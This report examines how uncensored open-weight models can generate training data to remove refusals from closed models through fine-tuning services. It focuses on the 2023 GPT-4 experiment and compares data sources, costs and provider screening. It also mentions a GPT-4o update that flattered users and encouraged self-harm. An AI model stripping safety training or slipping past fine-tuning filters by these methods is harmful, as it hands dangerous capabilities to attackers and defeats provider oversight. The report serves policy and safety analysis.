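# Uncensored open-weight models as a source of training data for attacks on closed AI services, and the question of who should have access to what

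## Open weights, closed services and fine-tuning

A large language model turns a prompt into text by running it through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry, programming and the tendency to decline certain requests. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use these closed models only through an app or a paid connection. A freely downloaded model can help someone attack a closed one by supplying training data. Governments, companies and researchers have argued for years over which kind of release is safer, but often as though each developer's choice affected only its own model.

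### Holding the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), while others fit on a personal device. Anyone with the file and a machine that can run it can use the model without an account with the developer, and the developer does not see what they ask. They can also train the model further, which changes its weights, and give the changed copy to others.

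Most of the reasons for wanting open weights are ordinary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed several in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A firm can run an open model privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing, and the developer cannot change or retire the firm's copy. The savings can be large. In AISI's tests, a long simulated hacking run cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic. AISI put the same run at $46 on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months, and at $1.19 on the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

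Open weights also benefit researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders study the safety of a system close to the state of the art. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, also defends open weights, arguing that they let states and institutions that will never build a leading laboratory run capable systems on their own machines, under their own law.

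### What a provider keeps

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Other people's software sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface, or API. The company that hosts the model and controls the API is the provider. Since every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can filter requests and answers, log who asks for what, check customers' identities and ban accounts. It can also replace the model overnight or switch it off. Under the policy in *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

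Developers combine these measures so that if one fails, the others still work, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the tests the review drew on, however, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. A provider's control is therefore partial. The comparison below covers the powers available, which a given company may use well or badly.

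| | Someone who has downloaded the weights | A provider hosting a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Can train them away | Decides what the model should refuse, and can retrain it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Can switch them off | Can run them on every request |
| Records of use | Keeps them or not, and the developer sees nothing | Can log who asks for what |
| Other users | Can pass copies to anyone | Can check identities and ban accounts |
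| Updates | Chooses whether to install a new version | Can change the model for everyone at once |
| Withdrawal | Keeps a working copy whatever the developer does | Can switch the model off |

Two OpenAI releases show how much the last row matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because it could stop offering the file but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that the model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

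Many people who use an open-weight model rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. That company can filter and log traffic much as the provider of a closed model does. But a determined customer can escape that company's controls by taking the same weights to another host or running the model at home.

### Safety training and uncensored models

A model trained only on large amounts of text will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, the same numbers that store everything else it has learned, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. Casper and colleagues think this is possible for every model, given enough data and training, and that tamper-resistant designs can at most make it laborious.

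Removing a model's training to refuse harmful requests usually takes much less effort than the training itself. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama-2-Chat on just ten harmful examples. Both models then answered a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that the examples did not cover. The researchers inferred that the fine-tuning had removed a general tendency to withhold knowledge the models already had, rather than teaching them anything new.

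An uncensored model is an open-weight model that never learned to refuse harmful requests or no longer does. *Guardrails Under Test* reports how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused in 57 percent of nearly 2,500 responses, but two whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Removing refusals sometimes damages a model's other abilities.

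People share uncensored models openly, above all on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on the site in 2025, so the uncensored ones are a small fraction, but they are not hard to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched the site by keyword, had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the results, and found 3,471 original uncensored models. It also found 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary hardware. Most of these were made by people other than the original makers, so taking down one page leaves other copies online.

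The totals are rough, because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand and 10a Labs did not measure how many models it missed or mislabelled. The count also covers only one site. Still, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month until November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once new software had automated most of the work. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives a simpler tally, by label alone: in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised missing safeguards.

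Download figures are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. But its definition includes models that never had safety training, such as the example it highlights, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads. Other developers use this general-purpose model as a base for their own, so a download is poor evidence that somebody wanted a model without refusals. It is safer to conclude only that several thousand such models are available to anyone who looks, and that an attacker who wants one does not need to make it.

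People who want an uncensored model are not necessarily attackers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". 10a Labs examined 1,643 published applications that use uncensored models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but not models that merely answer everything. In early October 2026 the site removed one model whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with much the same advertising.

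### Fine-tuning as a service

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, includes a sample file that pairs the question "What is the weather in San Francisco?" with a call to a weather-lookup tool with San Francisco filled in. Further lines do the same for Minneapolis, San Diego and other cities. Training adjusts the model's weights a little at a time to make the desired responses more likely. If this works, the model then calls the tool for any city, including those not in the file.

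Fine-tuning can require little data. OpenAI sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. It says a job can take from several minutes to hours.

A fine-tuning service lets customers train a provider's closed model further on their own examples. The customer uploads a file, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets back the name of a customised model they can use through the API. The customer never sees the model's weights, but their data has changed them. In this one respect, the customer is like someone who has downloaded an open model.

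A harmful example has the same form as the weather example, but it pairs a prohibited request with an answer that complies. Training shifts the weights towards compliance as readily as it would towards using a weather tool. Henderson and colleagues ran their test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile similar to an open model's, and that policymakers should stop treating the two as opposites.

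That goes somewhat too far, because the customer of a fine-tuning service gains only one of the powers in the table, the power to alter the model. The provider can read the uploaded file, test the customised model before handing it over, and watch how the customer uses it. This report calls these checks screening. The provider can also shut the customised model down. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Henderson and colleagues themselves conceded that closed models might eventually prove easier to protect, with some loss of privacy for customers. How similar the two risks are depends on how well the screening works.

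### Three decisions about access

Developers and governments must decide separately who may download a model's weights, who may query a hosted model, and who may fine-tune it.

Letting people download a model's weights is the only access decision that nobody can reverse. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on staged releases, in which a developer offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

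Offering a model only through queries gives the provider much finer control, because it can treat each customer differently and change its mind later. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company released it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Under this arrangement, called vetted access, a provider gives a capability only to users whose identity or purpose it has checked.

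A provider can let anyone query a model but allow very few customers to fine-tune it. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, had extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o in February, but only for current customers, according to a post on its Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

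Companies decide separately whether to release a model's weights or offer fine-tuning, and an attacker can use one company's open model against another company's closed one. The attacker downloads an uncensored open model and has it write harmful examples on a private machine, where no provider can see the work. The attacker then uploads the examples to the closed model's fine-tuning service. If screening misses them, fine-tuning on the provider's own computers removes the model's refusals, as researchers showed with GPT-4 in 2023.

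Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It is common and usually innocent, and OpenAI recommends a form of it to customers who want a small model to imitate a large one. Normally the stronger model is the teacher, and the other model gains skill from its outputs. In this attack, the teacher is typically the weaker model, an uncensored open one whose outputs train the closed model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker ends up with an altered closed model that answers these requests with its greater ability.

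## The 2023 experiment on GPT-4 with data from an uncensored Llama 2

In November 2023, six researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford University removed most of the refusals from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, without access to its weights. They used an uncensored open model to write harmful examples, then submitted these to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 95 percent of their test requests, and that anyone could repeat the work for less than $245. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training that penalises a model for harmful answers.

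Researchers had already done something similar to weaker models, including the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo that Henderson and colleagues described. GPT-4 was no more resistant, although it was reasonable to expect that it would be. The experiment also added a source of training data that needs little human writing, since a freely available model produced all the answers.

### Making the training data

Three undergraduate research assistants read OpenAI's usage policy and wrote 69 requests that broke its rules. The requests covered every prohibited category except child sexual abuse material, which the team left out because producing it is illegal. The team took the rest from AdvBench, a collection that other researchers had published earlier that year.

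The answers came from an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta had released in 2023. One of the researchers read the resulting 539 pairs of requests and answers and sorted the answers into three classes. Fully harmful answers did what the request asked. Partially harmful answers did so too, but also discouraged the user from going ahead. The remaining answers did not do what the request asked, and the team discarded them, which left 340 pairs. More than a third of the output was therefore unusable, even though the model had been chosen for its lack of refusals.

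The 340 pairs came to 87,743 tokens (words and pieces of words), about 65,000 words in all. Customers of OpenAI's service could control only the training file and the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

An ordinary customer could not have done this to GPT-4 in November 2023. Three days before the paper appeared, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described GPT-4 fine-tuning as an experimental programme that customers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply to. Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI as red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's agreement to find its faults. They were therefore testing the service before its general release, and their result was a warning about what could happen once more customers had access.

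### What changed in GPT-4

The researchers tried the altered model on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's policy. It gave harmful answers to 56 of them, or 94.9 percent. The original GPT-4 had done so for only four, or 6.8 percent, as had the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those four were mild requests, including ones for tax advice and advertising copy for gambling, and the researchers doubted that three of them clearly broke the policy.

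The test used only 59 requests, but the change is much too large to be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 86 to 98 percent for the altered model's rate and about 3 to 16 percent for the original's. One researcher generated the answers and another labelled them without knowing which model produced each one. This guards against bias in the labelling, although nobody outside the team checked the labels.

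An attacker would gain little if the training also made GPT-4 much less capable. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran the original and altered models on five standard tests and compared them with the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The maximum score is 1.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, altered | GPT-3.5 Turbo, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic and professional subjects | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
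| AGIEval | Performance on exams designed for people | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense about whom or what a pronoun refers to | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA | How informative answers are (the team did not score their truth) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

The training left GPT-4's abilities almost intact for ordinary purposes. The largest loss was three points, on WinoGrande. The altered GPT-4 stayed far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of the five tests, and on TruthfulQA all the models scored near the top of the scale.

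### The cost

The $245 figure is an estimate of what it would cost to repeat the experiment using commercial services, not what the team spent. It covers writing the requests, generating the answers, sorting them and fine-tuning the model.

The requests were the largest cost, at an estimated $135. The assistants' work took about an hour, which the team priced at $17 and then scaled up as if someone had been paid to write the AdvBench requests too. Sorting the answers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, would have cost $0.08 each, or about $43 for all 539. The team put the total for everything before fine-tuning at $180, which leaves about $2 for running the uncensored model, enough for nearly 20 minutes at the quoted rate of $6.50 an hour for a suitable processor.

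The uncensored model accounted for about one percent of the total cost. It was worth more than that because it saved the team from writing hundreds of answers by hand. But even in 2023, the cost of such a model was no obstacle.

For the fine-tuning, the provider charges for each token on each pass through the data. The team's figure corresponds to three passes:

87,743 tokens × 3 passes × $0.24 per 1,000 tokens ≈ $63

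Adding the $180 gives about $243. The price of $0.24 was the team's guess, since OpenAI had not published one for fine-tuning GPT-4. They multiplied the price for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, $0.008 per thousand tokens, by 30, because using GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much as using GPT-3.5. OpenAI's price list from that week supports this ratio for input tokens, which cost $0.03 per thousand for GPT-4 and $0.001 for the new GPT-3.5 Turbo.

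The guess turned out to be too high. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* lists a later price of $90 per million tokens for GPT-4. At that price, the same training would have cost about $24 and the whole project a little over $200. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to all paying developers in August 2024, it charged $25 per million tokens, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Three passes over a file of this size would then have cost less than $7.

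A later version of the paper misprints the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080 per thousand tokens. The correct price is $0.008, as given in the first version and in the price list OpenAI published in August 2023. Fine-tuning the model would cost $21 at the misprinted price, but the paper puts the cost at $2.10, which matches the correct one.

The estimate leaves out failed attempts and the researchers' own time, so someone starting from nothing would probably spend more. But one person could afford even several times the estimate, and for GPT-4 in 2023, getting into the experimental programme would have been harder than paying for the training.

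### Willingness and knowledge

It may seem odd that a weaker model could be of any use against a stronger one. The explanation is that a harmful answer requires two things of a model, willingness to give it and the knowledge to get it right. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built both into a formula for grading answers to forbidden requests:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

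Here "refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it does not. "Specific" and "convincing" are ratings of the answer, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A model scores zero if it declines, regardless of its capabilities, or if it agrees but produces nothing specific or convincing.

Safety training mostly affects whether a model will answer a request. On this account, training on Llama 2's answers made GPT-4 stop refusing, and the knowledge in its later answers was already in GPT-4. An attacker therefore does not need an open model that knows as much as the closed one, only one good enough to produce examples of compliance.

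The small amount of data needed is the experiment's strongest evidence that fine-tuning taught GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests rather than giving it the information to answer them. For an April 2024 revision of the paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 again on random portions of the original file. With a tenth of the file, around 30 pairs, the model still gave harmful answers to nearly all the test requests. About thirty short answers could hardly contain the information needed for 59 different requests. The smaller file did leave more answers in the partially harmful class, with some discouragement still attached, as one would expect if it had less effect on the model's habit of refusing.

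Work on harmless tasks is consistent with this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers, errors included, often did better than the weaker model. One explanation the paper offers is that the strong model already has the relevant concept, and the weak answers only get the model to use it. In one test, the researchers put five examples with the weak model's answers into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on such answers. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning, or better. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so these models must already have had the ability.

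OpenAI has treated a model's willingness and its knowledge as separate problems. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to refuse unsafe requests and also filtered hazardous biology out of its initial training data. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals, but making a model willing to answer does not restore facts it never learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company then tried to make the larger model dangerous by fine-tuning it with its own advanced training tools. The model still did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for serious risk in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It might have fallen short even without the filtering, but in either case fine-tuning did not make up for the missing capability.

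### How far the experiment supports this

The experiment is good evidence that training on the Llama answers made GPT-4 more likely to comply with harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that an attacker gets access to GPT-4's full knowledge of dangerous subjects, mainly because of how the researchers chose the requests and judged the answers.

The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests are for essentially the same thing. Some of the test requests may have closely resembled ones GPT-4 had just been trained to answer, so the 94.9 percent figure is a poor guide to how the altered model would respond to unfamiliar kinds of requests.

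Another problem with using familiar requests is that the uncensored Llama 2 had itself written usable answers to hundreds like them. An attacker interested only in such requests could have kept using Llama 2, for free and without an OpenAI account. The attack helps an attacker only with requests that the open model handles badly and GPT-4 could handle well, so those matter most for judging the danger.

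Zhan and colleagues say that the altered model tended to refuse requests outside the range of its training examples, and that the important case is subjects in which weaker models are not proficient. They got past some of these refusals with additional prompting, but they reported only individual examples and no success rate, so the paper does not show how reliably an attacker could reach the knowledge that makes GPT-4 worth attacking. It does show that refusals on harder subjects became easier to overcome, since the original GPT-4 kept refusing under the same prompting in at least one of the examples.

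It makes sense to count partially harmful answers as successes in a measure of willingness, because an answer that does what the user asked and then advises against it has still complied. The three classes did not grade how accurate or complete an answer was, which is a more serious gap. The paper says an expert had to find useful information in an answer for it to count, but the labelling instructions in its appendix mention only whether the answer addressed the request and whether it discouraged the user.

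Later work on other ways of getting past a model's refusals shows how much this can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one type of attempt succeeded 96.0 percent of the time if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7 percent of the time if the answer also had to be specific and convincing. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known correct answers and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent, depending on the method. Zhan and colleagues had a person read every answer, which is much more reliable than searching for refusal phrases, so their result is unlikely to be inflated that much. But it does not show whether the altered GPT-4 answered as well as GPT-4 could have, or only about as well as Llama 2.

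The five standard tests do not settle this either, because they cover ordinary subjects. Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers can lower its performance towards the weaker model's level on the subjects those answers cover. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports this effect in mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on solutions from three weaker models, and its accuracy often fell well below its original level. In a separate task, accuracy fell further as the quality of the weaker model's answers declined. The quality of GPT-4's harmful answers could have fallen in a similar way without affecting its MMLU score. The 2023 experiment did not include a direct test, which would compare the altered GPT-4 with the uncensored Llama 2 on difficult questions that have known answers and that GPT-4 would originally have refused.

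The team also fine-tuned GPT-4 only on answers from Llama 2, and not on answers from a better open model, a worse one or human writers, so the results don't show how much the choice of model mattered. They also don't show whether an attacker needs an uncensored model at all, since harmful examples are available from other sources.

Despite these limits, the experiment showed that a few hundred examples from a free model were enough to make GPT-4 comply with a broad range of requests it had refused, with little damage to its general abilities. It remains uncertain how much dangerous knowledge an attacker would have gained.

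### OpenAI's first response

When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen training data for unsafe examples using its standard moderation filter and a second system powered by GPT-4. It is unclear whether the experimental GPT-4 programme used the same checks at first. If it did, they let through a file in which every example was openly harmful.

Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, and the company added protections. Accounts of how well these worked conflict. When the researchers ran their method again, they found that OpenAI now filtered out certain harmful requests, which made the attack harder, but they wrote that their training examples still passed the company's safety mechanisms. A separate group that tested OpenAI's new developer tools that December reported that the service blocked the method.

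Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have tightened its filters in the weeks between the two tests, or the filters may have treated the two groups' files differently. The paper's later history does not settle which. Zhan and colleagues published it at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, and their revision from that April repeated word for word the sentence about their data still passing. There is no sign that they ran a new test, so the sentence is evidence only about November 2023.

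Public descriptions of the work were sometimes misleading. *GPT-4 developer tool can be exploited for misuse with no easy fix* (2023), a short Siebel School notice about a *New Scientist* article, credited the team with discovering 340 prompts that could draw dangerous information out of the tool. The 340 items were training examples, and ordinary GPT-4 would mostly have refused the same requests. The danger came from letting a customer train the model on them. OpenAI could therefore protect GPT-4 by checking what customers uploaded or by restricting who could fine-tune it, and it did both over the following years.

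## Whether an attacker needs an uncensored model

Zhan and colleagues took their harmful examples from an uncensored Llama 2, but an attacker may not need such a model. If another source would have worked as well, GPT-4 would have been just as exposed even if nobody had published an uncensored model. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for how far releasing an open-weight model raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models. Other groups ran similar attacks in late 2023 with data from different sources, and their results allow a rough comparison. Most of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

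### Ten examples from a public collection

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes in full the $0.20 test on GPT-3.5 Turbo that Henderson and colleagues later summarised for policymakers. Qi and Zeng's team trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then gave it 330 prohibited requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted only 5s as harmful.

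The model gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of the requests before this training and to 88.8 percent after training on ten examples. Larger sets made little difference (87.0 percent with 50 examples and 91.8 percent with 100). The rate rose less for Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat, to 50.0 percent with ten examples and about 80 percent with 50. The researchers checked that the training and test requests did not overlap, so their result is better evidence of a general loss of refusals than the GPT-4 experiment, in which both sets of requests came from the same sources.

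No uncensored open model was involved. The examples came from a collection that Anthropic had published a year earlier and that Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to talk to its own models and provoke them into saying harmful things. It then released all 38,961 conversations so that others could study the failures and prevent them. So in each of Qi and colleagues' examples, a hired worker had written the request and one of Anthropic's unreleased models had written the answer.

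Anthropic paid most of these workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, ten conversations would have cost $15 to $19 to commission, but anyone can download them for free.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3 percent. One person could have written these examples in an afternoon, so an attacker in 2023 did not need an uncensored model, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

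### Harmful examples and GPT-4

GPT-4 was better protected than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2023 a group led by the research organisation FAR AI tried to fine-tune both models on harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's filter rejected the files for GPT-4 but accepted them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose harmful-answer rate rose from 12.7 percent to 59.4 percent with 10 examples and 76.7 percent with 100. An attacker who wanted to fine-tune GPT-4 could no longer rely on downloading a well-known harmful dataset.

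PKU-SafeRLHF also relied on open models. Pelrine and colleagues credit the dataset to *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a sibling dataset. The sibling dataset's questions came partly from Anthropic's collection, and its answers all came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Reviewers labelled 55 percent of the resulting pairs unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later and larger version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with 265,000 pairs. The team trained the raw versions of Meta's Llama models only to follow instructions, then had them write the answers. WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote 14 percent of the requests.

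The Peking University researchers wanted material for teaching models to behave safely and for building filters. They were not looking for models without refusals, and they gave other reasons for avoiding Meta's finished chat models, including transparency about the training data. But the models they used had never learned to refuse, so these also count as uncensored. Without such models, the team would have needed another way to get its harmful answers. Anthropic's collection shows that one existed, at least for a company with its own models and the money to hire workers.

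The history matters less to an attacker today because these datasets are already public. Even if every uncensored model disappeared, hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pairs would remain.

### Training data with nothing harmful in it

An attacker may not need harmful examples at all. Pelrine and colleagues took another 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with answers that reviewers had labelled safe. The pairs passed OpenAI's filter, and training GPT-4 on them raised its harmful-answer rate on the 520 AdvBench requests from 0.8 to 71.2 percent.

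The researchers measured both of those figures with a prompting aid. The aid had almost no effect on the original GPT-4, so the training mattered, but it was not solely responsible for the result. Without the aid, training raised the rate from zero to 37.3 percent. That is still a serious loss of protection from a small file of harmless text, though well short of the 94.9 percent that Zhan and colleagues reached with harmful examples. The two groups used different test requests and graders, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

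Harmless data was also an unreliable way to weaken refusals. After Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 1,000 everyday instructions from Stanford's Alpaca set, its rate of harmful answers was 1.3 percent with the aid and zero without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more easily affected: Qi and colleagues found that one pass over the Alpaca instructions raised its rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and that Dolly, a set of ordinary questions with answers written by people, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. They worried mainly that honest customers might weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

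Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one pass over Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of three open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on Souly and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, which is far from full compliance. For closed models, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on files that contained some wrong answers. When about 10 percent of the answers were wrong, the model already gave significantly more harmful output than the untuned version. Wrong answers are not quite harmless data, but a filter that looks for prohibited requests is unlikely to catch them.

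Researchers don't fully understand why harmless training weakens refusals. One possibility is that any further training disturbs what the model learned earlier. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these answers weakened refusals far less than training on the originals. Most of the effect seems to come from unfamiliar text, so who wrote the answers matters even when they contain nothing prohibited.

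Fraser and colleagues also give a reason for caution about small differences between sources. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random numbers the software starts from. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled varied from 73 to 82 percent. Pelrine and colleagues report only one figure for each dataset. The jump from 0.8 to 71.2 percent is far too large to be random variation of this kind, but a difference of a few points between two sources could be.

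### Closed models as writers

A closed model can also write the examples if it does not refuse, either because it is old enough or because the subject is mild enough. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write prohibited questions and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, to write the answers. Training on 100 of these pairs was enough to undo the refusals of eight open models, in under an hour on one processor. The team had ruled out human writers as very expensive.

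Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4 write 60 hostile, conspiracy-minded answers to questions about the American politician Hillary Clinton, then fine-tuned GPT-4 on files that included some of these question-and-answer pairs. With 30 pairs, the model answered all 20 test questions about her negatively, compared with one in 20 before. Slanted answers are a different kind of harm from answers to prohibited requests, but the result shows that an attacker can get training data on a chosen subject from the model being attacked.

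The drawback for the attacker is that the closed model's provider can log this work and retire an old model that answers too freely.

### The sources compared

Human writers cost less than Yang and colleagues suggest if the attack needs only a few examples. If a writer spends ten minutes on each answer and earns the $17 an hour that Zhan and colleagues allowed for writing requests, the 340 answers in their file would take 57 hours and cost about $960. But around 30 pairs were enough in their later test, and writing that many answers would take five hours and cost $85. The ten that sufficed for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $30.

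The table compares the sources. Its last column covers what a provider could learn before the attacker uploads the file and what might stand out in the file.

| Source | Cost to the attacker | Volume | Fit to a chosen subject | What a provider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored open model | About $2 of computing for 539 answers in 2023 | Unlimited, but some answers are unusable | Good, within the limits of what the model knows | Nothing until the upload, then openly harmful text |
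| Public harmful dataset | Free | Fixed: 38,961 conversations in Anthropic's collection, 265,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF | Limited to subjects its makers covered | Nothing until the upload, but the provider can download the same dataset and look for matches |
| Closed model | Ordinary API charges | Large, unless the provider intervenes (Yang and colleagues collected 23,384 pairs) | Good on subjects the model does not refuse | Every request and answer, and the account that sent them |
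| Human writer | About $3 an answer on the assumptions above | Small | As good as the writer's own knowledge | Nothing until the upload, then openly harmful text |
| Benign data | Free | Large: about 15,000 pairs in Dolly | Poor, because the data does not deal with the subject | A file with nothing prohibited in it |

### How much the open model adds

The case that open models add little rests on how few examples these attacks need. Ten to a hundred were enough in most of the experiments, and an attacker can download that many, write them by hand or get them from an old closed model. An uncensored model can supply unlimited examples, but that hardly helps somebody who needs 30. Harmless data also weakened GPT-4's safeguards, so a provider could not make its service safe even by blocking every harmful example, whatever its source. On this view, the weak point is the fine-tuning service. Henderson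 and colleagues therefore advised policymakers, who were then considering export controls on open models, to concentrate on overseeing how people use models.

People who think open models matter more can accept all of these results and point out that most of them come from a time when screening was weak. As providers learn to block known datasets, a fixed public collection loses its value, and it may not cover the attacker's subject anyway. An uncensored model can keep producing new examples on any subject. It is also faster than a human writer, and using it leaves no records with a provider, whereas using a closed model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this lack of oversight among the risks of open weights.

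The subject of the training examples matters less if the training generalises to other subjects. In Qi and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with harmful requests in all 11 categories after training on ten examples, which suggests that almost any harmful data would work. However, Zhan and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-4 still tended to refuse requests unlike its training examples. If stronger models generalise less, an attacker would need examples similar to the requests they want answered, and a model that writes those on demand would be more useful than a general collection.

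The argument about filters is weaker than it first appears. Novel examples help against a filter that recognises particular texts, but not much against one that classifies texts by meaning, because their subject is still prohibited. Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter blocked Zhan and colleagues' file, just as it blocked the examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The test was not clean, because OpenAI already knew about the attack and may have learned to recognise that file. Still, by December 2023 the best-known harmful examples from an uncensored model were doing no better than public ones, and the harmless examples were getting through.

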